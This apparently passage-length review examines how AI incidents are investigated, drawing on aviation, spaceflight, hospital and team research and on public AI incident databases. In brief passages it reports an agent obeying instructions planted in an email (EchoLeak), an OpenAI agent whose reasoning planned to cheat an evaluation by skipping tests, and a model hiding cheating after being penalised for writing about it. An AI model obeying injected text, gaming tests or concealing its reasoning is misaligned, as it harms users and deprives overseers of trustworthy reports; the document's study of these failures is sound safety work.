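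The cognitive error is harder to identify. The model may have failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. It is unclear from public accounts which error occurred. Developers would probably fix the first by marking outside text more clearly, and the second by changing how the model ranks competing instructions. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and a record of the repair. They say the same material would help show whether the repair was adequate.

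Such records may not be kept for long. When Ezell and colleagues were writing, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements to store nothing. These limits protect users' privacy, but investigators may have nothing to examine if a failure is discovered after two months. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for an initial period, and for longer in riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

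EchoLeak shows how the framework generates questions, but it is a single example based on public information. Ezell and colleagues did not test whether two investigators using the framework would reach the same answer, or the right one. The framework also has no separate category for the people who act on an agent's output. An aviation scheme they cite as a model counts poor supervision and organisational decisions as causes, but their own three groups concentrate on the agent and its surroundings. An analyst who applied them to the translation case could therefore describe the software's error thoroughly without considering the officers.

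### Hindsight and the search for one cause

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how easily anyone could have foreseen it, which is called hindsight bias. The police officers were reading a Hebrew sentence about hurting people, next to a picture of a bulldozer. One Language Log commenter was still surprised that they did not recognise "good morning", a phrase that students might learn in the first week of an Arabic course.

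Hindsight makes it easy to blame whoever was closest to the harm. According to Behind Human Error's *Hindsight Bias*, investigators of large, complex systems typically attribute more than 70% of critical incidents to human error. That figure may reflect where investigators stop asking questions as much as how accidents happen. Dekker (2017), in *The Field Guide*, warns that psychological labels can give an illusion of understanding, and "overreliance" on AI can easily become such a label. Saying that the officers relied too heavily on the translation explains very little until someone finds out what on the screen or in their orders made a check seem unnecessary.

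The usual remedy is to reconstruct what people could see at the time and ask why their decision made sense to them. This doesn't necessarily excuse them. The officers knew that none of them had read the original, and even without knowing the outcome, they could have looked for an Arabic speaker. Severity ratings made before a product's launch also help, because a team that scores a failure only after an arrest will almost certainly rate it as more severe.

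Dekker also rejects the idea of a single root cause. He argues that accidents come from several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". A common technique called the five whys illustrates the problem. If an analyst starts by asking why the police arrested the man, the answer is that the translation looked like a threat. The reason it did may be that the software had been trained on too little colloquial Arabic. But if the analyst starts by asking why nobody checked the translation, the answers lead to police procedure instead. Both lines of questioning can be accurate, but each misses the repair that the other would identify.

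Regulators and managers still have reasons to ask for a root cause, since a list of 20 contributing factors can leave everyone waiting for somebody else to act. A draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Ezell and colleagues quote, required companies to report a root cause analysis after a serious incident. A reasonable compromise is to record several factors and name who can change each one. After a prompt injection, for example, the developer can improve the filter and the organisation using the agent can block websites known to carry malicious text. Investigators should also record how sure they are of each cause. According to Sidhu and colleagues, one classification scheme used by the AI Incident Database marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". Every technical explanation of the "good morning" error would be marked "potential".

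### Failures that do not repeat

Conventional software usually responds the same way to the same input under the same conditions, but a language model may not, because it normally chooses its words partly at random. *The postmortem with no root cause* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, argues that this defeats the usual method of asking "why" until a cause is found. The last answer is that the model sampled a bad token, or piece of text, which is accurate but gives engineers nothing to repair.

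Better records can help investigators analyse a failure. Ezell and colleagues ask for the exact version of the model, its temperature (a setting that controls how much its choices vary) and the random seed (the number from which the software generates those choices). With these and access to the same system, an investigator has a better chance of reconstructing the event. Investigators can also measure how often the same input fails instead of trying to explain one run. If an agent obeys a hidden instruction in 30 of 100 runs, and in 2 of 100 after engineers change the filter, the engineers have learned something useful about the cause, even though they can't predict any single run.

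Checking a repair takes many more runs when the failure is rare. Suppose a model fails once in every 100 attempts on average and a repair has no effect. Engineers who then run the model 100 times still have about a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and could easily conclude that the repair worked. With 300 runs, the chance falls to about 5%. Even then, they have tested only one input, and people will phrase their requests in other ways.

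Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can help investigators explain a failure. Ezell and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. But they also cite research showing that such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer. Training can make this problem worse. In one experiment, penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

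An investigator should treat an agent's written reasoning as a lead to follow up. Suppose that, in a case like EchoLeak, the reasoning attributes a request to the user when it came from an email. The investigator can run the task again with the email clearly marked as coming from a stranger. If the agent now ignores the instruction, confusion about the source becomes a more likely cause. If it still obeys, the stated reason was probably wrong or incomplete. Comparing the reasoning with the log of actions takes less work and can expose plain contradictions, but it can't show what caused the behaviour.

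### Using language models to infer causes

Incident databases contain far more cases than people are likely to have time to analyse carefully one by one. In *Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents*, Mylius (2024) proposed having language models read incident reports and infer possible causes, which researchers could then combine across many cases. Sidhu and colleagues describe the work as a demonstration of fault tree analysis. It began as a four-week project on an AI alignment course, and Mylius says the method could be useful if people keep its shortcomings in mind.

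*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) applies a language model to the whole AI Incident Database, sorting incidents using classifications from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and rating the severity of the harm. MIT's causal classification records whether a person or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intended, and whether the problem arose before or after release. The "good morning" arrest would presumably be classified as caused by an AI system, unintended, and after release. These categories are useful for counting incidents, but an engineer could not tell from them what to repair.

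MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small check of the model's labels. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on 10 incidents so that the team could compare their classifications with the model's. The sample included one incident from each of seven risk areas and a second from each of the three most common. MIT calls this a pilot for a larger study, and 10 cases are too few to measure accuracy precisely. Even if a model matched the reviewers on 9 of them, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

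Agreement with human readers is also a limited test of whether a model has found the cause, because the model and the readers use the same reports. In the translation case, Magid wrote that the Arabic for "good morning to you all" differs from "hurt them" by a single letter, while Arab News reported no apparent similarity between the phrases. A model and two reviewers could all accept the one-letter explanation and be wrong.

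A more cautious use of language models leaves the analyst in charge. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) proposes an assistant that suggests further causes while a person builds the tree. For the arrest, it might suggest that the post reached the police through automated monitoring, and the analyst could then look for evidence. But an analyst who starts from a plausible list may stop looking for causes that aren't on it.

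A better test of automated analysis would use incidents whose causes investigators had already established from logs and experiments. Researchers would give the model only the early reports and check whether its conclusions matched the investigators'. The incidents would have to be ones not covered in the model's training data, and the companies that hold the logs would have to cooperate.

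## Evidence from aviation, spaceflight, hospitals and teams

McGregor's case for an AI incident database relies on aviation, where investigators have spent decades working out the causes of accidents from flight recorders and wreckage. Aviation also has a confidential system for reporting close calls, which Shneiderman recommends as a model.

### How aviation studies its failures

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year. According to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, investigators collect facts from the site, maintenance records and interviews, then reconstruct the sequence of events and determine a probable cause. They try to finish within 12 to 24 months. The agency's staff then track whether organisations act on its recommendations.

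In investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the airline and the manufacturer can supply experts, since they know the equipment best. They also have an interest in the result, so the NTSB limits their role. According to *The Party System*, they cannot send lawyers, and they cannot help analyse the evidence or write the report, although they can submit proposed findings. *NTSB Investigation Process* notes that the investigators do not decide who is to blame or legally liable.

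The NTSB has no power to enforce its recommendations. The encyclopedia entry *National Transportation Safety Board* reports that by 2014 recipients had adopted 73% of about 14,000 recommendations "in whole or in part", a category that could range from full compliance to token changes.

The confidential system dates from the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December 1974. The plane hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and a controller misunderstood each other. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but airlines had no means of passing on such warnings. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says in *Safety through confidentiality* that United also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),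 which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, but that the FAA did not know what to do with the information.

The FAA opened its own reporting scheme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The pilots' union argued that the FAA, which can punish pilots, should not receive their reports. NASA took over in April 1976 and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report to NASA. Someone who broke a rule by accident and reports it within 10 days normally avoids a fine or a suspended licence. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents, or people the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. Two analysts read each report within five working days. If they find a hazard, they send an anonymised warning to an organisation that can deal with it. They may also phone the reporter to clarify what happened. NASA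 then returns the part of the form with the reporter's name and destroys the original report.

By the end of 2023, the system had received 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Some alerts led to fixes. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. A solar power plant in the California desert repositioned its mirrors after pilots reported blinding glare, and complaints declined. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports involve no broken rule, so immunity cannot be the only reason people file them.

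NASA cannot order anyone to correct a hazard, and the number of reports it receives does not measure safety. Reports rose from 65,656 in 2020 to 106,087 in 2023, which could reflect more danger, more flights after the pandemic, or more willingness to report.

### The 81-fold figure

McGregor writes that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. He attributes the fall to decades of improvements in safety systems and training, and says air travel is safe "in part" because the industry habitually examines itself. His figure comes from a post on a personal blog, *Aviation safety evolution (2019 update)* (Javier, 2020), which combpairs a public accident database with airline traffic figures. Using a five-year average for deaths, the post reports a fall from 3,218 deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres in 1970 to 40 in 2019.

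The same post contains a smaller figure, a 12-fold fall in fatal accidents per million flights, from 6.35 to 0.51. The result also depends on the end year, since Javier (2019), in *Aviation safety evolution (2018 update)*, had reported a 16-fold fall a year earlier.

The figures differ largely because aircraft now carry more people over longer distances, which increases the number of passenger-kilometres by which Javier divides the deaths. About 71% of accidents happen during takeoff or landing, according to *Number of Yearly Fatalities due to Air Transport Crashes, 1918-2021*, so longer flights lower the death rate per passenger-kilometre without making takeoff or landing safer. The 12-fold and 16-fold figures are therefore better measures of whether the industry has learned to prevent crashes.

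Even that smaller improvement had many causes. Engines, navigation and training all improved over the same decades, and neither McGregor nor Javier estimates how much each contributed. Older figures suggest that confidential reporting was not the main cause at first. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reproduces a table in which American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60, 9.1 in 1971–75 and 3.8 in 1981–86. Three-quarters of that fall came before NASA's reporting system existed, in years when airlines were replacing propeller aircraft with jets. But accident investigators were already at work in the 1950s, so the table gives little indication of how much they contributed.

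More recent figures are consistent with continued learning. Hayes, in *Flying safer than ever*, reports that the number of airline accidents that kill passengers has halved every ten years for three decades. Investigation probably made flying safer, but the overall trend doesn't show by how much, because technology also improved in that period. The two effects are hard to separate, since many recommendations from investigations are for new equipment.

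### Warnings before the Washington collision

A recent disaster shows what can happen when an industry has good reporting systems but does not act on the reports. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The helicopter was on a published route that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. At the route's maximum height over the Potomac's eastern shore, a helicopter would have been only about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

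Many people had noticed the danger. Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, according to the investigators' analysis that Homendy (2026) gave Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Radar records show that helicopters on two of the local routes came within 500 feet of airplanes 348 times between January 2018 and February 2025. A working group that formed after a near miss at the same spot in 2013 had recommended removing or relocating the route, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026), but the FAA did neither.

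FAA reviewers overlooked some of the warnings. An automated system flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the events as a near midair collision. Other warnings never reached the people who could have used them. A helicopter could set off a collision warning in an airliner without the helicopter's crew ever knowing. When one helicopter operator learned that its aircraft had been causing these warnings, it changed its procedures. Control tower staff had identified the crash site as a hotspot and proposed changes to the route charts, but the FAA's air traffic organisation resisted.

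The NTSB lists the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. In terms of the four steps, people had noticed the failure and understood much of its cause before the crash, but the design had not changed. The FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts within two months of the crash.

The investigation led to 50 further recommendations, and it is too early to say what they will achieve. Under one of them, the FAA would require cockpit displays that show nearby traffic. The NTSB had recommended similar equipment for sightseeing flights after a 2019 collision in Alaska, but the FAA declined in November 2024 to add such requirements. That proposal would not have covered the American Airlines jet, but NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) says such a system could have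 given the jet's crew a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. Homendy complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (July 2026) that the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps.

One crash cannot show how often warnings go unused. If an airport moved a helicopter route after ten reports and no collision followed, the NTSB would have no crash to investigate. A fairer test is to compare many organisations over time.

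### Rockets, airlines and liver transplants

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, compared learning from success with learning from failure, using orbital launches around the world from 1957 to 2004. They related each launch's outcome to the organisation's numbers of past successes and failures. An organisation's chance of success rose with the number of failures it had already had. Madsen and Desai concluded that organisations learn more from failure than from success and retain that knowledge longer, and that the size of a failure affects how well they learn from it.

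In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, but NASA treated the flight as a success. A few months later foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry, killing seven astronauts. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* reports that investigators then went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews. *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010) reports that Desai advises organisations to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for a disaster. The advice is sensible, but the Atlantis launch shows that an organisation can easily overlook a near miss when the mission succeeds.

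The statistical method may produce evidence of learning where none exists. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* explains the problem with simulated data. A rocket maker that never improves might have one launch in 100 fail at random. An analyst sorts its launches by how many failures came before them. The launches with no earlier failure form a run of successes that ends in the first failure, those with one earlier failure form a run that ends in the second, and so on. In every completed run the failure comes last, when the company has the most successes behind it.

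A calculation that includes both running totals will therefore make past successes appear to raise the chance of failure and, since the overall failure rate has not changed, make past failures appear to lower it. The company will seem to have learned from its failures even though it has learned nothing. The usual tests of statistical significance do not detect the error, because they are unreliable when a running total can drift indefinitely.

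*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applies the standard method to 41,704 liver transplants in the United States. Hospitals appear to learn strongly from failure with the real deaths, but the apparent learning is about twice as strong when deaths are assigned at random.

A more reliable method is to test whether a recent death affects the next few operations. Across more than 111,000 transplants, a patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, from a base of about 1.1%, if the previous patient at the same centre had done so, though the estimate is imprecise. Deaths further back, up to ten transplants earlier, had no clear effect. This is evidence against quick learning, but hospitals may still learn more slowly. Ten transplants take about three months at the average pace, and a hospital may need longer than that to investigate a death and change its procedures.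 The records also identify only the transplant centre, so they cannot show whether individual surgeons learned.

Madsen and Desai's result is weak support for the idea that failure teaches more than success, because the flawed method tends to produce that result. The critique does not prove them wrong, since their analysis differs in its details from the simulations and nobody reran it for the critique.

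Haunschild and Sullivan studied which failures US airlines learned the most from between 1983 and 1997, measuring learning by later falls in accident and incident rates. They focused on whether an airline's past failures had varied or similar causes. A 1997 Southwest Airlines accident, for example, had six causes, including birds in an engine, a badly handled decision to abandon takeoff, and a flight attendant who ordered an evacuation without telling the captain. By contrast, a 1995 Delta accident had one cause, a flight attendant who had not sat down before turbulence.

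Airlines whose failures had more varied causes went on to have lower accident rates. An airline executive described one way this can happen. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots had taken off without removing ice from the aircraft, and a maintenance crew had forgotten to replace covers on two engines. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline looked for a common factor and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had encouraged both the pilot and the mechanics to hurry. If both accidents had involved ice, the airline might simply have blamed the pilots.

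Variety in the causes of past accidents helped mainly specialist airlines, which have simpler operations. More complex, generalist airlines benefited instead from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. The statistical critique also lists this study among those that may have the flaw. The critique concerns the effect of the number of past accidents, so it may matter less for the effect of their variety. But the two effects are hard to separate completely, because an airline needs several accidents before their causes can vary much.

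### Individuals and teams

Organisations learn through people, and people do not always learn from their own failures. In *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach ran five experiments in which 1,674 participants answered questions and were told whether they were right. Each question had only two possible answers, so being told "wrong" also revealed the correct one. Yet people who were told they had failed did worse on a later test, even when they could earn money for learning. The researchers think this happens because failure threatens people's self-esteem, so they stop paying attention.

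Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2022) replicated the effect but found that it weakened when the task was framed in terms of losses or when the feedback gave the correct answer outright. This suggests that people can learn from failure if somebody spells out the lesson. Incident reports often leave the lesson out, as with the unexplained "good morning" mistranslation.

A study of heart surgeons found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* notes that surgeons did better after accumulating successes and worse after accumulating failures. The study used the method criticised in the critique, but that method is biased towards the opposite result, so the bias does not easily explain this finding. A simpler explanation is that less skilled surgeons have more failures, unless the analysis fully allowed for differences in skill.

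Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach also found that participants learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes. This is encouraging for shared incident databases, because a designer who reads about another company's mistake has less pride at stake. But remembering the answer to a two-choice question is much easier than working out which part of a product to change.

The strongest positive evidence comes from debriefs, in which people discuss a task they have just finished and what to do differently next time. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average, an effect of 0.67 standard deviations, so the average person who had a debrief would outperform about 75% of those who had not. The effect was similar for teams and individuals,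 and in simulated and real settings. Keiser and Arthur (2021) later combined 61 studies of after-action reviews, a form of debrief that began in the military, and found a somewhat larger effect of 0.79.

These studies mostly compare having a debrief with having none, so they do not show that discussing failures helps. Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, tested this more directly with soldiers during a series of navigation exercises. After each day's training, one group reviewed only its failures and the other reviewed both failures and successes. The group that reviewed both improved more. Before the reviews began, both groups had more detailed explanations for their failures than for their successes. Thinking about what had gone well gave the soldiers new ideas about their performance.

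An AI incident database records what went wrong but seldom the similar cases that went well. If an AI agent obeys a hidden instruction in some runs and ignores it in others, engineers may learn more by comparing the two sets of runs than by studying the failures alone. Debrief studies are also limited because they generally measure task performance, which a team can improve without reducing rare, serious harm.

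### Hospitals

Hospitals have tried to copy aviation's reporting systems on a large scale. *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies, of which eight compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors and 35 examined what reporting achieved. The review found evidence that hospitals changed their procedures or working conditions after incidents, but little evidence that patients did better as a result.

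Changing a procedure is the third step in learning from failure, and reducing harm is the fourth. If a hospital relabels a drug after a nurse gives the wrong dose, incident reports will not reliably show whether wrong doses have become rarer, because nurses who have just heard about the problem may report more of them.

Incident reporting may have helped hospitals even though the evidence of benefit is weak. The benefit is hard to measure because serious harm from any one error is rare, and a hospital that introduces reporting everywhere at once has no comparison group. But Macrae (2016) argues in *The Problem with Incident Reporting* that health care copied the wrong parts of aviation's approach. Hospitals encouraged staff to report as much as possible and collected more reports than anyone could properly investigate. Managers also treated the number of reports as a measure of safety. In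 his view, hospitals should focus on the most informative incidents and put more effort into investigating them and acting on the results.

Investigating an incident does not guarantee a good repair either. In *The Problem with Root Cause Analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) object to the search for a single cause, but most of their criticisms concern how hospitals use the analysis. Hospitals often examine each incident on its own and miss patterns across organisations. They may choose weak remedies, and staff may never hear what came of their reports. Martin-Delgado and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies and concluded that root cause analysis helps to identify causes but does not lead to effective measures against recurrence.

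Many failures never reach an investigator. Tucker and Edmondson, quoted in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, studied nurses at work and found that hospitals were not learning from the everyday problems their staff encountered. Fear of blame is one likely reason. When Edmondson asked executives what share of failures in their organisations deserved blame, they usually said 2% to 5%, but they said 70% to 90% were treated as blameworthy.

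### Conditions for success, and how AI compares

The clearest gains came when people reviewed a recent task and soon did a similar one again. AI developers are well placed to do the same because they can rerun a failed task many times, which airlines cannot do with a crash. But rerunning the software does not test how people respond to its output.

Confidential reporting depends on protecting the people who report. NASA's aviation reporting system works partly because the FAA can waive penalties it would otherwise impose. Several proposals would copy this system for AI, but a promise of immunity from regulators would do little to reassure an engineer who mainly fears losing a job or angering a product team. An AI scheme would also need to protect staff from their employers.

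Aviation also gives investigators access to the evidence and keeps companies out of the analysis, while AI companies usually hold the logs and study their own failures. A lesson from one airline often applies to the rest. This is less true of AI systems, because people use them in many different settings. Haunschild and Sullivan found that airlines learned more from failures with varied causes, but all of those failures involved aircraft.

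The other condition is that someone with the authority to change the design must use the investigators' findings. Los Angeles airport could repaint its own taxiway, and the helicopter operator could rewrite its own procedures. Before the Washington collision, the people who saw the danger most clearly could not move the route. Many of the AI practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed were in a similar position.

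## What public incident databases can and cannot show

Public AI incident databases rely mostly on news stories, and their editors, unlike air accident investigators, have no direct access to the evidence. Their records can establish that a kind of harm has happened, and often who was involved, but they rarely explain why and cannot show how often it happens.

### From news story to numbered incident

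A record in the AI Incident Database usually begins when someone submits a link to a news story through a web form. The submitter can stay anonymous, according to *When Artificial Intelligence Fails* (Rodrigues, Resseguier and Santiago, 2023). Editors check the story's title, author, date and text, and store it as a "report".

They then decide whether the story describes an incident. In the October 2026 version of their guide, Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions to ask:

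- Is there a specific event?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did the system help to cause the event?
- Did somebody suffer harm, or nearly suffer it?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

A story about a danger that has not yet led to such an event can go into the database as an "issue" instead. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of issues that built up in the review queue during the database's first two years.

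If the database already has a record of the event, the editor adds the story to it as another report, along with any later lawsuits and apologies. If there is no record, the editor creates an incident with its own number, a title and a neutral description of about 500 characters. The editor also names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use), the people harmed and the systems involved. These entries contain what sources allege, and the editors do not investigate whether the allegations are true.

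*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an incident record with two of its news reports. One said an "automated machine" at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey had punctured a can of bear repellent, leaving one worker in critical condition and another 54 in need of treatment. The other said a robot had punctured the can and 24 workers had gone to hospital. The editors' description mentions a robot and 24 people in hospital, but neither it nor the passages quoted from the two stories explain why the robot hit the can. A warehouse engineer could learn from the record to test robots near aerosol cans, but not whether to improve the robot's camera, its grip or the way staff stack the shelves.

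Editors match new reports to incidents by hand. Russo and colleagues built software that compares the wording of a report with existing incidents and lists the most likely matches. It scored 15 to 25 percentage points higher on their measures with full descriptions than with titles alone. But they tested it only on reports that already belonged to an incident, so the results do not show whether it can recognise a new event.

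Editors and outside researchers can also label incidents using classification schemes. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) designed one for types of harm, and another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers technical causes. When the database held more than 750 incidents, 214 had CSET harm labels and 188 had labels for technical cause, so a search by technical cause covered at most about a quarter of the collection.

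### Four databases and their sources

Three other collections are often mentioned alongside the AI Incident Database. The UK-based AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in 2019. The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and MIT runs the AI Incident Tracker.

| Database | Where entries come from | What qualifies | How entries are sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
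| AI Incident Database | Submissions by editors and the public, mostly news stories | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | Developer, deployer, harmed party and system, with optional labels for harm and cause |
| AIAAIC Repository | Mainstream media coverage, found through alerts, newsletters and public submissions | A sudden event that becomes public and causes, or could cause, harm | System, incident, issue or dataset, then by country, sector, technology, purpose, risk and harm |
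| OECD monitor | Reputable news media | Actual harm for an incident, plausible harm for a hazard | Incidents and hazards |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | The AI Incident Database's definition | Cause, severity, and seven areas of risk with 24 subdivisions |

A contributor assesses, classifies and summarises each AIAAIC entry before the managing editor approves it. Rodrigues and colleagues report that an event normally needs coverage by a trusted mainstream outlet such as Reuters to be included, and that technical press coverage alone is not enough. AIAAIC's definition of an incident also requires that the event "becomes public", so a failure that a company keeps secret does not qualify.

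All four databases depend on the press, directly or through another database. If the same deepfake scam appears in all four, the entries may come from a single newspaper article, and their agreement adds little evidence that the article was right.

In November 2023, AIAAIC had almost 1,200 entries drawn from more than 8,100 reports, while the AI Incident Database had 583 incidents and 215 issues. AIAAIC's entries also include systems and datasets that people have criticised, so its larger total doesn't show that its editors found twice as many incidents. The AI Incident Database had grown to 962 incidents by March 2025. In 2026, its three leading contributors alone were credited with 1,151 new incidents. MIT's tracker classifies incidents from that database, so adding its total to the others would count the same events again.

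Some collections do not last. Rodrigues and colleagues also studied Where in the World Is AI, which had 415 entries and has since gone offline. Another list, also called the AI Incident Tracker but unrelated to MIT's, apparently stopped growing in June 2021. Researchers using either to study trends would have seen incidents appear to stop when the editors stopped adding entries.

### What editors found hard

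*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2025) describes the cases that gave editors the most trouble. One difficulty is deciding when an incident begins and ends. For example, the Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials introduced the faulty parts of the algorithm, and the harm has no obvious end, because many of the children went into foster care. The scandal brought down the government, but the database counts it as one incident (number 101), the same as a security robot colliding with a toddler in a shopping centre (number 51).

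Disinformation campaigns are also hard to count. Atherton and McGregor now allow one record for a whole campaign and another for a notable episode within it, and the same report can support both. This helps people find the episode, but anyone who adds up the records will count part of the campaign twice.

Popular products can also fail many people in the same way. If a chatbot with millions of users gives a harmful answer to one user in a thousand, thousands of people will receive one, too many for editors to record individually. Editors can save work by grouping these cases as variants of a known incident, but only if they know that the causes were alike. Reports of car crashes, for example, often lack the technical details needed to distinguish one from another.

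It can be unclear whether an incident caused harm. One incident concerns a claim that YouTube recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. The editors included it, though it is hard to identify anyone the recommendations injured. The recommendations may have harmed political life more widely. The CSET classification separates observable harms, such as injuries, from harms that depend on social norms. Its developers repeatedly refined their definitions and examples, but annotators still disagreed, partly because their experiences differed.

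The causes of incidents are often unknown, and some will remain so. Companies know more than journalists, but Paeth and colleagues point out that a company may not have kept adequate logs, or that a customer may have modified the system. Editors must also judge whether the harm would have happened without AI, which may be impossible to establish. Paeth and colleagues argue that people should record incidents despite this uncertainty, as they do in aviation. The comparison is fair but limited, because an aviation investigator can usually reduce the uncertainty by examining the aircraft, while a database editor has to wait for someone else to publish more.

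A classification of technical failures is also of little use for incidents in which the technology works as intended, such as when a scammer uses voice-cloning software to produce a convincing imitation of somebody's son.

### What the press leaves out

Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories and may report harm to some groups more than others. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), only a small fraction of the AI incidents journalists cover reach the AI Incident Database, and nearly all of those come from English-language media.

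The AI Incident Database also depends heavily on a few people's time. Its *About* page lists 902 new incidents from its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, 156 from all anonymous contributors combined, and 93 from the next named contributor. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that they stopped looking for more reports on an incident when new articles added nothing, or when they ran out of time. The number of reports attached to an incident therefore does not measure how serious it was or even how much coverage it received. The database also has seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system for locating gunfire by sound, and Richards and colleagues warn that this concentration could reflect the interests of a small group of editors.

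News stories also leave out much of what engineers need. Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More* compared three public databases and found that they tended to record the sector and location of an incident, but too little about the causes of harm, its effects and the response to it. Two wrongful arrests involving facial recognition may look identical in the press even if poor training data caused one and a blurred photograph caused the other. Turri and Dzombak suggest that investigators may need details such as the system's training data and any later retraining to tell such cases apart.

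Better sources allow much better analysis. Richards and colleagues cite Macrae, who identified 24 organisational, cultural and technical sources of risk behind the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. He could do this because public agencies had investigated the crash and published their findings. Most incidents in the database have no such investigation.

In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, presented at a workshop in May 2026, Turri (2026) still listed finding the causes of failures as a challenge. She proposed a mandatory repository under federal oversight, an anonymous channel for engineers, and a register that describes AI systems before anything goes wrong. If editors linked such a register to incident records, they could follow a system's history, but they would still need usage figures to calculate how often it failed.

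Near misses are especially scarce, because prevented disasters rarely make the news. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses but excludes many useful ones by design. Atherton and McGregor say that a robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked. A false legal citation that a lawyer notices before filing normally does not qualify either. These exclusions keep the collection manageable, but they also mean that a designer can read about many failures without learning which safeguards stopped similar ones.

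### What the records reveal about responses

Richards and colleagues accept that the database is poorly suited to teaching engineers how to avoid technical mistakes, but argue that news stories are good evidence of how companies, victims and governments behave after an incident. They analysed all 962 incidents (4,743 reports) in the March 2025 edition and sorted them by who was harmed and who had built and used the system. They then read the reports on the 48 incidents for which editors had tagged at least one response.

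Members of the public who had not chosen to use the system suffered harm in 39% of incidents, users in 35%, and vulnerable people in 34%. These groups overlap. In almost 45% of incidents, the same organisation developed and deployed the system, so it should have been clear whom to ask for an explanation.

Explanations were still rare. Editors had tagged 163 reports as official responses from the organisations responsible, but only five met the definition. They included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages, and a statement from Google about inaccurate historical images from its Gemini chatbot. The companies said they intended to improve but did not say what they had learned or what they would do differently, so none of the responses would qualify as a post-mortem.

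The other tagged reports were mostly indirect statements from companies or reactions from other people. After pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of classmates, parents pressed the school to act, police opened an investigation, and state lawmakers promised new legislation. Police had not recovered the images, which made the people responsible harder to identify. Richards and colleagues count the case among those with no known developer or deployer. The reports could not have helped an engineer fix anything, but they show how demand for a new law developed.

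Richards and colleagues conclude that having an identifiable organisation to blame does not make a response more likely. Incidents in which the same organisation developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but 33% of the cases with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involved deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the cases with tagged responses.

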